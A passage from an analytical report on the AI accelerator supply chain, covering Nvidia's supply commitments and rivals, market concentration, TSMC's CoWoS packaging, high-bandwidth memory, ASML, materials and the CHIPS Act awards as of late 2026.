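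Nvidia has also bought much of its supply years ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). They reached $279 billion by July, mostly in long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*), and $390 billion by October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia was also expected to take more than half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2026, followed by Broadcom and AMD (Zuhair, *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*). Some of the money pays for capacity that only Nvidia can use. In November, Nvidia announced that Kinsus would increase its substrate capacity dedicated to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold (Nvidia, 2026).

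Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that this buying denies rivals enough capacity at TSMC and elsewhere. That effect is plausible because supply is short. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* ranks TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers among the tightest limits on AI chip production, and Nvidia expects demand to exceed its supply until at least early 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive. Even a rival with a better chip can sell only as many as TSMC has the capacity to make. It is harder to show that Nvidia intends to shut rivals out, since any company growing this fast would have to book capacity in advance.

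The commitments could also hurt Nvidia. Its products cost about $29 billion to make in the October quarter, so $390 billion would pay for more than three years of production at that rate. Nvidia expects to grow by about 75 percent in its next fiscal year, which would use up the supply sooner. If AI spending fell, Nvidia would owe money for memory it could not sell. Tom's Hardware reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and its chief executive until November 2026, had apparently begun to question whether the strategy was sustainable.

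### The rival accelerators

| Accelerator | Designer | Maker of the main dies | Large users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Google, with Broadcom and MediaTek | TSMC | Google, Anthropic |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon, with Marvell and Alchip | TSMC | Amazon, Anthropic |
| AMD Instinct | AMD | TSMC | Meta, Microsoft |
| Other custom chips designed with Broadcom | Meta, OpenAI, ByteDance | TSMC | Meta |

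Google's TPU is the strongest alternative. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs. It held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI. Google designs the architecture, and Broadcom helps turn it into a chip that TSMC can manufacture. Some analysts rate the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, as good as or better than Nvidia's Blackwell on certain measures of efficiency, according to IBTimes Australia.

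Google has also begun selling TPUs to other companies. According to Agents Squads' *The $121 Billion Question*, Anthropic has committed to more than a million Ironwood chips from 2026, which will need over a gigawatt of power. On Epoch AI's scale, that is at least 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Amazon designs its Trainium chips at its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, and its current system connects 144 Trainium3 chips. Anthropic was an early large user, with an estimated 400,000 Trainium2 chips around the end of 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*. Amazon still buys Nvidia GPUs, and in August 2026 the two companies announced that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million of them by the middle of 2028, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Amazon likely keeps buying them partly because it rents computing power to thousands of companies whose code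 already runs on CUDA.

AMD's business is the most like Nvidia's because it sells GPUs to anyone. Agents Squads puts AMD's share of the AI GPU market at about 8 percent, and Storm cites a SemiAnalysis projection of about 10 percent by mid-2026. Both figures leave out TPUs and Trainium. Most of AMD's accelerators have gone to Meta and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI, which relies mainly on estimates from 2024. AMD now has its own 72-GPU rack, called Helios.

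AMD has had to offer generous terms to win business. When OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy six gigawatts of AMD chips, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing if the project met its targets. The Information reported in *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* that AMD's chips were starting to win over customers even before Huang resigned, and it expects his departure to help AMD.

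Broadcom, another American fabless designer, develops chips to order. Besides its work on the TPU, it helps Meta with its MTIA accelerators and is developing a chip called Jalapeno with OpenAI. The Machine Behind AI's *Chip Design*, an unsigned online guide, also lists ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a customer. It puts Broadcom's share of the market for custom AI chips at about 70 percent and Marvell's at about 25 percent.

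A custom chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so it makes sense only for a company that would use a great many of them. Few companies are that large, but they account for most of the demand. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If those five switched from Nvidia to other chips, Nvidia's market share would fall sharply even if it kept every smaller customer.

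### Several designers, one manufacturer

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When market shares are measured in percent, a monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

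The table below assumes that Nvidia supplies 60 percent of AI computing power and Huawei 6 percent, roughly its share of AI chips in 2025. The split of the other 34 points is less certain, and the table gives 22 to Google, 7 to Amazon and 5 to AMD. TSMC makes the chips of all four American designers but not Huawei's, so its share of manufacturing is 94 percent and the share of Huawei's manufacturer is 6 percent. The last column assumes that Nvidia loses half its share, split equally among Google, Amazon and AMD.

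| | Now | If Nvidia lost half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 60% | 30% |
| Google | 22% | 32% |
| Amazon | 7% | 17% |
| AMD | 5% | 15% |
| Huawei | 6% | 6% |
| **Herfindahl index, designers** | 4,194 | 2,474 |
| Equivalent number of equal designers | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| **Herfindahl index, manufacturers** | 8,872 | 8,872 |
| Equivalent number of equal manufacturers | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With Nvidia at 60 percent and Huawei at 6, the assumed split of the remaining 34 percent makes little difference, since any split puts the designers' index between 3,636 and 4,792.

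A developer that replaced half its Nvidia chips with TPUs, Trainium and AMD accelerators would be better protected against a price rise or a design fault at Nvidia, but no better protected against a blockade of Taiwan. The manufacturers' index falls only if designers move to another foundry. If 20 percentage points of TSMC's share went to Samsung, the index would drop to 5,912. Moving TSMC's own production to Arizona would reduce the danger from a blockade but leave the index unchanged, because the index is based on each company's share, regardless of where its fabs are.

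The index understates how hard it is to switch designers. Google and Amazon keep most of their chips for their own data centers, so a company that wants to own its hardware has fewer designers to choose from. Custom chips also create a new dependence on Broadcom and Marvell. If those two really have 70 and 25 percent of the custom-chip market, that market's index is at least 5,525, which is higher than the index for accelerator designers.

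### What Taiwan designs

Taiwanese companies design some parts of accelerators and the servers that hold them. MediaTek, best known for phone processors, works with Google on one version of the TPU. Google designs the part that does the arithmetic, and MediaTek works mainly on the circuits that move data on and off the chip. According to press reports in 2025, Google chose MediaTek partly because it charged less than Broadcom and had close ties to TSMC.

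Alchip and Global Unichip (GUC) are design-service firms that turn a customer's logic into a physical layout and arrange for a foundry to make the chip. Storm lists Alchip with Broadcom and Marvell as designers of custom chips, a business growing by about 50 percent a year. TSMC owns about 35 percent of GUC, which also licenses ready-made circuits for connecting a chip to high-bandwidth memory. If either firm closed, its customers would still have their architecture but could lose many months while another firm redid the layout.

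These firms' combined share of accelerator design is small. If the figures for Broadcom and Marvell in The Machine Behind AI are right, all other design partners together hold about 5 percent of the custom-chip market, though MediaTek's work for Google could raise that share.

Taiwan has a much larger share of the market for baseboard management controllers, small chips that let an operator start, monitor, update or shut down a server remotely, even when its main processors are off. The Taiwanese designer ASPEED has about 70 percent of the world market, and one of its main competitors, Nuvoton, is also Taiwanese. The controllers are cheap and do not need a leading-edge fab, so another company could design a substitute far more easily than it could replace a GPU. But server makers would have to rewrite and retest the controllers' software, and until they did, a shortage could delay racks worth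 millions of dollars.

### Risk to buyers, influence for Washington

Buyers pay much more because of Nvidia's market position. If Nvidia had earned a 55 percent margin in the October quarter, about the level Huxiu implies for Nvidia's closest competitor, the same products would have cost customers about $65 billion instead of $115.8 billion. Because supply was limited, lower prices would not have produced more racks. They would mainly have shifted profit from Nvidia to its customers.

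Nvidia's control over who gets scarce chips may matter more than their price. It also supports some of its customers financially. Shilov puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Subtracting the $390 billion for supply leaves about $150 billion for customers. Nvidia can therefore strongly influence which new cloud companies grow.

Reliance on one designer also exposes the whole industry to that company's mistakes. Huang's resignation on November 12, 2026, was a test of this risk. Kerravala argues that Nvidia passed in the short term, since it raised its forecast and has supply agreements that run to the end of the decade, but that it has yet to show who will set its direction. Nvidia has planned its products through 2028, so a bad decision now might not affect its chips for several years.

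Governments outside the United States also worry about American export rules, which Nvidia has to obey. A country that builds its AI program on Nvidia's racks could lose access to the next generation if the US government restricts its export. Nvidia faces tighter rules on chips for China, Southeast Asia and overseas data centers, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026).

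Some American officials see that dependence as an asset. Huang and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, argued that the United States should want foreign developers to build on American chips and software. In their view, developers who learn CUDA will keep buying American hardware, and refusing to sell to them would let Huawei take the market.

But dependence gives Washington power only if it is willing to cut countries off, and every cutoff gives them another reason to develop substitutes. Foreign governments can also pressure Nvidia. In September 2025, China's market regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken antimonopoly law in connection with its purchase of Mellanox, a deal that had needed Chinese approval.

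The United States could also keep its influence abroad if Nvidia lost its dominance. If Google, Amazon and AMD took half of Nvidia's share, as in the table, foreign buyers would still rely on American designers and be subject to American export rules. Washington would lose influence if buyers moved to Huawei. It can therefore welcome competition among American designers with little loss of influence, but software that lets developers move easily from Nvidia to Google or AMD could also make it easier for them to move to Huawei.

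## Memory, packaging and machines: what a US wafer factory does not replace

In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC announced the first US-made production wafer of Blackwell, the accelerator generation before Rubin. It came from Fab 21, TSMC's factory near Phoenix, Arizona, but Nvidia still had to send the chips to Taiwan for the final steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*. Each Blackwell accelerator has two large dies and eight stacks of HBM3e memory, which TSMC joins using CoWoS, and all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan, according to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication. The accelerators in large AI data centers need CoWoS, though some simpler Nvidia chips do not. The memory came mostly from South Korea.

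The route has not changed since. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 but has not announced which chips the plant will handle, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). No other CoWoS plant has opened in the United States.

In peacetime the detour hardly matters. A finished wafer weighs about 130 grams and sells for thousands of dollars, so air freight adds little to its cost. In a blockade, Arizona could keep making dies that nobody could turn into accelerators. For a design like Blackwell or Rubin, the number of accelerators the industry can make is

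accelerators = min(dies ÷ 2, memory stacks ÷ 8, packaging capacity)

Suppose that factories outside Taiwan could supply dies and memory for 50,000 accelerators a month but package only 5,000. They would produce 5,000 a month, and doubling the number of wafers would not increase that output.

### How CoWoS works

An accelerator needs far more connections to its memory than an ordinary circuit board can carry. Each stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data connections, so eight stacks have more than 16,000. CoWoS puts these connections on an interposer, a thin, very finely wired layer between the chips and the substrate.

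In the original version of CoWoS, the interposer is a piece of silicon. A fab uses older equipment to print the wiring on a wafer and makes copper-filled holes in the silicon to carry power and signals down to the substrate. TSMC tests the logic dies and places them face down on this wafer, next to the memory stacks. Tens of thousands of tiny solder bumps connect each die to the wiring. TSMC then fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer until the copper shows, and cuts the wafer into modules. Each module goes onto a substrate and is tested again.

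Blackwell and Rubin use a newer version, CoWoS-L. Its interposer is mostly resin and copper wiring, with small silicon bridges only where two chips need the densest connections. This allows larger packages, but the materials expand by different amounts when heated, which can bend the package and break connections.

Packaging mistakes are expensive because the parts are already finished. A failed package can waste two good logic dies and eight memory stacks. If each of these ten parts has a 99 percent chance of bonding correctly, and one failure ruins the package, about 90 percent of packages work (0.99¹⁰). At 99.9 percent per part, about 99 percent work. A new packaging plant therefore needs very low defect rates before customers will trust it with their most valuable chips.

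Packages are also getting bigger. Engineers measure them against the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimeters. TSMC now makes packages with five times that area and is developing versions with nine and 14 times, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a report on TSMC's October earnings call. By area alone, a 300-millimeter wafer could hold at most 16 of the current packages, nine of the next size or five of the largest. Fewer fit in practice, because rectangles leave gaps at the edge of a round wafer. TSMC is therefore working on CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel.

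### Where the packaging capacity is

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. In late 2025, analysts typically estimated it at about 75,000 wafers a month and expected well over 100,000 by the end of 2026. TSMC plans to expand capacity by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* (2026). That rate would multiply capacity about 19 times in five years. Even so, the lines have been full since 2024, and orders extend into 2027.

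C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." TSMC planned to spend between $6 billion and $12.8 billion on packaging, testing, mask making and related work in 2026, or 10 to 20 percent of its $60 billion to $64 billion capital budget.

Much of the new capacity will be in Taiwan, where TSMC has packaging plants in six places. The newest is Chiayi, in the south. The discovery of archaeological remains delayed one of the first two plants there, according to TrendForce. In August 2026, a Taiwanese minister said TSMC would add three more plants in the second phase of Chiayi's science park, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. But the first Chiayi plants will not relieve the AI shortage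 immediately. Equipment makers cited by Wallstreetcn expect them to start mainly with a different kind of packaging, for Apple, and add CoWoS later.

### The American packaging plants

TSMC wants to offer CoWoS packaging in Arizona before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). In July, Taiwan's government approved TSMC's plan to send $20 billion to its Arizona subsidiary, partly for a packaging plant, as Han (2026) reported in *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*.

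TSMC's longer-term plans are vaguer. Its current Arizona plans include six wafer fabs and two packaging plants, and in July it announced that it intended to build more of both. The additional investment will bring the total to 12 facilities, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Neither TSMC nor the department has specified how many of the four extra facilities will do packaging. Wei told analysts that there was no firm schedule and that the pace would depend on the market. If most of the four are wafer fabs, Arizona could end up making more dies than it can package.

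Amkor, an American company that packages and tests chips for others, may start sooner. Amkor and TSMC signed a memorandum in October 2024 under which TSMC would buy packaging and testing from Amkor's planned plant in Peoria, Arizona (Amkor and TSMC, 2024). They replaced this loose arrangement with a ten-year agreement in June 2026 (TSMC and Amkor, 2026). In late 2025, Amkor planned to finish the first building in mid-2027 and begin production in early 2028.

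Amkor has since won commitments from more customers than the first phase can serve, a good sign that companies will pay for American packaging. In September 2026 it announced a second phase that would raise the campus from 33,000 to about 93,000 square meters of cleanroom and the total investment to about $12 billion. Construction of the added space, nearly two-thirds of the planned total, should begin only in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029.

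Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, said the company's partnership with Taiwan Semiconductor would give customers a full US-based supply chain, from silicon to tested devices (Reiser, 2026, *Amkor Stock Rises on Taiwan Semiconductor Partnership*). That could be nearly true for a phone chip, but an AI accelerator would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a substrate from Asia.

The American foundry GlobalFoundries will supply another part, the silicon interposer. In October 2026 it agreed to make interposers for TSMC in New York in a five-year, $2 billion deal, and it plans to increase production from the first half of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026). Interposers do not need EUV machines, so an older fab can make them. But until a CoWoS line opens in Arizona, TSMC would have to send the interposers to Taiwan too.

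### Intel's alternative

Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico and Malaysia. Its method, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), connects neighboring chips through small silicon bridges built into the substrate under their edges, rather than through a full-size interposer. The chips' other connections go straight down into the substrate. The bridges use less silicon than an interposer and avoid the problem of fitting large rectangles on a round wafer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which improves the power supply to demanding memory such as HBM4.

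In November 2026, Intel and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would use EMIB for chips it designs for Azure, its cloud business. The deal is part of a wider agreement that also covers Intel's server processors (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). The companies did not disclose which chip will use EMIB, when production will start or what Microsoft will pay. Microsoft designs both accelerators and ordinary processors, so the deal may do little for AI chips.

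TSMC has reason to welcome the competition, since Wei said that extra packaging capacity elsewhere would help it sell more wafers, which bring in most of its revenue. A designer could buy dies from TSMC in Arizona and have Intel package them in New Mexico, possibly before TSMC's own Arizona packaging plant opens. The main uncertainty is whether Intel can package the largest accelerators in quantity with few defects. In October, Wei said he believed no other company was producing packages as large as TSMC's current ones. He may be biased because Intel is a competitor, but Intel has yet to show a comparable product in volume.

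A designer also cannot switch an existing chip from CoWoS to EMIB late in development, because the positions of the connections, the power supply and the cooling all depend on the package. The designer has to plan for Intel's method early or prepare two versions.

### How high-bandwidth memory is made

HBM starts as DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The manufacturer etches thousands of holes through each DRAM die, fills them with copper and grinds the wafer until it is less than a tenth of a millimeter thick. It then stacks eight, 12 or 16 dies on a base die that controls the stack, and bonds them so that the copper columns line up. One bad die or connection can spoil the whole stack.

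The copper columns give HBM its speed. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 connections that each carry 8 gigabits per second, so it delivers about 2 terabytes per second, many times what a laptop's memory module delivers. AI models need this speed because an accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text, and its arithmetic units sit idle if the memory is too slow.

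Three companies make nearly all HBM outside China. SK Hynix had 57 percent of HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung 22 percent and Micron 21 percent, according to the research firm Counterpoint. Samsung's share has probably grown since, because it also supplies HBM4 for Rubin. SK Hynix and Samsung produce mainly in South Korea, so a stoppage in Taiwan would not directly halt most of the world's HBM production.

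The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also depends partly on Taiwan. SK Hynix buys the base dies for HBM4 from TSMC. Micron, the American supplier, makes HBM in Taiwan and Japan and does much of the packaging in Taichung, Taiwan. A buyer that replaced Korean memory with Micron's to rely less on Asia would therefore depend more on Taiwan, at least until Micron's American fabs open.

### The memory shortage

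Rapid construction of AI data centers caused a shortage of memory chips and pushed up prices in 2026, according to Reiser. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by roughly 90 percent in the first quarter. Part of the reason is that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so it uses wafer area that could have produced about 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. At 1,000 racks a month, Nvidia's Rubin GPUs would use wafer area that could have produced memory for nearly 4 million laptops every month.

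Memory makers have earned very high profits. On TSMC's July call, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin. A company with that margin charges about seven times what its products cost to make, while TSMC, at 67.7 percent, charges about three times. High margins normally encourage new factories, but a memory fab takes years to build and equip. Buyers who need memory sooner have signed long contracts, which is why Nvidia owes so much to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

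The American projects will come too late for this shortage. SK Hynix is building a $3.9 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, which it plans to open in the second half of 2028. The plant will stack and package HBM, but the memory dies will come from South Korea, so it will not replace a Korean wafer fab.

Micron's plans go further because they include making the wafers in the United States as well as packaging HBM there. At the end of 2025, it expected its first new fab in Boise, Idaho, to produce wafers in mid-2027. It started construction near Syracuse, New York, in January 2026 and expected production there around 2030. Substantial output will come later than the first wafers, because Micron then has to install more machines, raise yields and have customers test the memory with their accelerators. Its existing fab in Manassas, Virginia, makes older kinds of DRAM for cars, industry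 and defense, and does not make HBM.

If Micron keeps to its schedule, the United States could be making memory wafers and packaging HBM by the end of the decade. That would remove a dependence that gets much less attention than its dependence on TSMC, even though a war in Korea could stop most of the world's HBM supply.

### ASML and its suppliers

Every leading-edge fab, in Taiwan or Arizona, needs EUV machines from ASML. The wavelength of the light explains why. The smallest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

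k × wavelength ÷ NA

where NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 at best.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest line at k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older immersion lithography | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

Chipmakers can print finer patterns with older machines by exposing a layer several times, but each extra exposure adds cost and chances for error.

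EUV light is very hard to produce and control. Inside the machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into plasma, which gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of the light. After 11 reflections, about 2 percent is left (0.7¹¹), so the source has to be extremely powerful.

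ASML took about two decades to make EUV work, with money from Intel, TSMC and Samsung. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, gave up on the technology. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, some for more than $200 million each.

ASML has its own irreplaceable suppliers. In Germany, Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the lasers. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, develops and builds the light source, and ASML makes other modules in Connecticut. The American parts help the US government influence where ASML may sell its machines, but the United States could not build a complete machine. In January 2022, a fire damaged an ASML factory in Berlin that makes parts for holding wafers in EUV machines. ASML repaired the damage without a significant loss of output, but a fire in a critical Zeiss building could be much more disruptive.

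Machine supply does not seem to be the main limit on chipmaking now. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that the company planned well ahead with its equipment suppliers and expected no bottlenecks in its expansion. An analyst on the same call said that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. TSMC can also wait for the newest machines. Wei said in October that it would adopt High-NA EUV in 2030, when he expects the technology to be mature and affordable, and denied that starting later than competitors was a disadvantage.

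Building a fab in Arizona does not change the dependence on ASML, but it does keep some of the company's machines safe from a war in Taiwan. ASML's factories would also survive such a war, so the company could slowly equip replacement fabs elsewhere.

### Materials

An American location helps more with helium than with any other material. The United States produces more than 40 percent of the world's supply, so in another crisis like the one in the Strait of Hormuz, an Arizona fab would be much less likely to run out than a Taiwanese one. The price it pays would still rise, because American producers can sell to the highest bidder abroad.

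China dominates the supply of gallium and rare earths. It produces almost all of the world's newly refined gallium and began requiring export licenses for it in 2023. In December 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States, and in November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year. A ban would hurt production of data center parts such as gallium nitride chips for power supplies and gallium-based lasers for optical links. It would not stop a fab from making an accelerator's main dies, because those are made of silicon.

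Rare earths matter more for the machines, because motors in lithography and other chipmaking equipment use rare-earth magnets to move wafers quickly and precisely. In October 2025, China announced export rules that singled out rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nanometers and below, with approval case by case. It suspended the rules in November, after a trade truce with the United States, so nobody knows how strictly it would have applied them. Existing machines would have kept running, but equipment makers could have had trouble building new ones or supplying spare parts.

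Japan has a similar position in photoresist, the light-sensitive film on a wafer. Japanese companies make about 90 percent of the photoresist for EUV. In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. Korean chipmakers kept their fabs running with inventories, new suppliers and shipments that Japan still approved, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A complete cutoff would have been harder to survive, because a fab has to test a new photoresist for months before using it in production. Japan is a close ally and is unlikely to cut off the United States, but an earthquake could have the same effect.

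### What the United States can make, and when

The dates below are for production in quantity, and most of them depend on companies meeting their own schedules.

| Step or input | US capacity in December 2026 | Earliest substantial US capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers for accelerators | 4-nanometer production at TSMC in Arizona | Now; 3-nanometer from the second half of 2027 |
| Silicon interposers for CoWoS | None in volume | 2028, GlobalFoundries in New York |
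| CoWoS packaging | None | 2028 at Amkor; by 2029 at TSMC |
| EMIB packaging | Intel in New Mexico | Now, but unproven for the largest accelerators |
| Memory wafers for HBM | None | About 2028, Micron in Idaho |
| HBM stacking and packaging | None in volume | Late 2028, SK Hynix in Indiana |
| Package substrates | Very little | No firm date |
| EUV machines | Light sources and some modules | No plans for complete machines |
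| EUV photoresist | Little | No firm date |
| Helium | Over 40 percent of world production | Now |
| Newly refined gallium | None in volume | Late 2020s, if planned refineries open |
| Rare-earth magnets | Small | About 2028 |

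## The CHIPS and Science Act

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022. The act provides $39 billion for awards to chip factories, and the Department of Commerce picks the projects and negotiates the awards with their owners. TSMC, Micron, SK Hynix and Amkor all have awards for the American plants they are building. Any company that builds a qualifying plant can claim a tax credit under the act, which also provides $11 billion for research.

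### Grants, loans and the tax credit

Most awards are grants. Commerce can also use up to $6 billion of the fund to back as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees. The loans can exceed the $6 billion because borrowers have to repay them, so the fund only has to cover the expected losses.

*Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined how Commerce set the award amounts. Commerce officials estimated how much profit each company would need before it would invest its own money, after counting tax credits and state aid. By July 2025 they had chosen 40 projects from 103 applications. The typical award covered 14.2 percent of a project's expected capital spending. For 27 projects, the company agreed to share its profits with the government if they far exceeded its forecasts. This discouraged companies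 from understating their prospects to get a larger grant.

Companies spend their own money first, and the Commerce Department pays them when they reach agreed milestones, such as finishing a building, installing machines or reaching a minimum level of production. Each milestone has an expected date, which a company can miss without penalty, and a later due date, after which it loses that payment. If the company misses a final date for the whole project, Commerce can demand back what it has already paid.

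The tax credit originally returned 25 percent of the cost of qualifying property. In July 2025, Congress raised the rate to 35 percent for property that enters service after 2025. Qualifying property is tangible and loses value over time, according to JD Supra's *All In*, so it includes machines and factory buildings but not land. The credit is refundable, so a company that owes less tax than the credit is worth receives the difference in cash. Construction must begin by the end of 2026.

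A company that takes an award may not substantially expand chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. Commerce's 2023 rules limit expansion to 5 percent of a plant's capacity for advanced chips and 10 percent for older ones. A company may build a new plant for older chips in those countries only if at least 85 percent of the output goes into products used in the host country. The law firm Orrick's *CHIPS Act* (2022) says the government can also take back an entire award if the recipient knowingly does joint research on sensitive technology with certain Chinese entities. The tax credit has a similar ten-year limit on expansion. These rules matter most to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which all have fabs in China and can keep running them.

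### The largest awards

| Company | Award | Funded projects | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $6.6 billion grant, $5 billion in loans | Three leading-edge fabs in Arizona | First fab complete; second due to start production in 2027 |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Fabs in Arizona, Ohio and Oregon; packaging in New Mexico | New Arizona fab in production since late 2025; Ohio delayed from 2026 to 2030 |
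| Micron | $6.4 billion | Memory fabs in Idaho, New York and Virginia | First new Idaho fab due in 2027, New York around 2030 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Two fabs and a research center in Taylor, Texas; expansion in Austin | First Taylor fab missed its original 2024 start |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | Fabs for older kinds of chips in Texas and Utah | First new Texas fab in production since December 2025 |
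| SK Hynix | $458 million grant, $500 million loan | HBM packaging in Indiana | Due to open in late 2028 |
| Amkor | $407 million | Packaging in Arizona | Production due in early 2028 |

GlobalFoundries won about as much as Texas Instruments, for older kinds of chips in New York and Vermont.

By April 2026, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42 percent, of the $31.2 billion it had awarded in direct funding, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). That percentage overstates progress on construction, because Intel received its full $7.9 billion without having to meet its remaining milestones, which Commerce removed in August 2025 in exchange for shares in the company. All other companies combined had received about $5.2 billion, or 22 percent of their awards.

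The other companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates and about half by the expected dates. Another 125 were in progress, nine of them behind schedule but not past their due dates. One company had pushed back two projects by two years to add a third that would open sooner. GAO does not name the company, but the description fits Micron, which added a second fab in Idaho and delayed its first in New York.

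### From grants to shares

President Trump asked Congress to repeal the act in March 2025, saying that tariffs would be a better way to get companies to build, but Congress kept it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then reopened the awards, telling senators that "4% or less" of a project's cost was a more appropriate federal share. TSMC and Micron got below 4 percent by announcing larger investments rather than giving up money. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that Micron's award grew by $275 million, and it found no award that Commerce had publicly cut or withdrawn by July 2026. Samsung's award is 12.8 percent of its planned $37 billion investment, so to reach 4 percent without giving up any of the award, it would have to raise that investment to almost $120 billion.

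Commerce amended its agreements with 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. Some amendments dropped requirements to provide childcare for workers, and others removed or changed profit sharing on three projects.

The research program changed much more, as Commerce canceled awards worth $7.8 billion of the program's $11 billion. The largest, $7.4 billion, was for Natcast, a nonprofit that the Biden administration had chosen to run a national semiconductor research center. Natcast had 200 members and was setting up a center for EUV research in New York and a prototyping plant in Arizona. In August 2025, Commerce declared that the government had created Natcast illegally and canceled the agreement. It recovered most of the money but lost $64.1 million in closing costs. Commerce also canceled a $285 million institute for computer simulations of chip factories.

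Commerce now plans to run the research center itself. As of May 2026 it had not yet discussed the plan with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to take part. GAO concluded that the change had resulted in the loss of at least two years of planning, and asked for detailed plans and timelines, which Commerce agreed to provide.

Since September 2025, Commerce has offered the research money to individual companies, often in return for shares, but little of the work it funds will add to the supply of AI accelerators this decade. It awarded $150 million to xLight, which is developing a new light source for EUV machines, and $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to search for new chipmaking materials. Five quantum computing awards totaling $775 million followed in September 2026 (Hsiao 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in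 CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*). In October, four companies received up to $389 million for work on power chips and materials (Evertiq 2026, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*). The newest award is up to $38 million for Diraq, another quantum computing company (NIST 2026, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*).

The government has also begun taking shares in return for factory awards. USA Rare Earth, which is building a mine and magnet plants, gave the government $277 million in shares for a $277 million award. Republican Senator Todd Young, who helped draft the act, objected after the Intel deal that Congress never meant the government to take large stakes in chipmakers (Nazzaro 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). The administration responds that taxpayers should share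 in the gains.

Taking shares in return for a grant can also cancel the subsidy. A grant alone makes a factory cheaper for its owner, but a company that gives the government shares worth as much as the award has raised money from an investor, and its American factory costs as much as before. That helps a start-up that cannot find investors, but it gives a rich company like Samsung little reason to choose Texas over South Korea.

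### The subsidy for one fab

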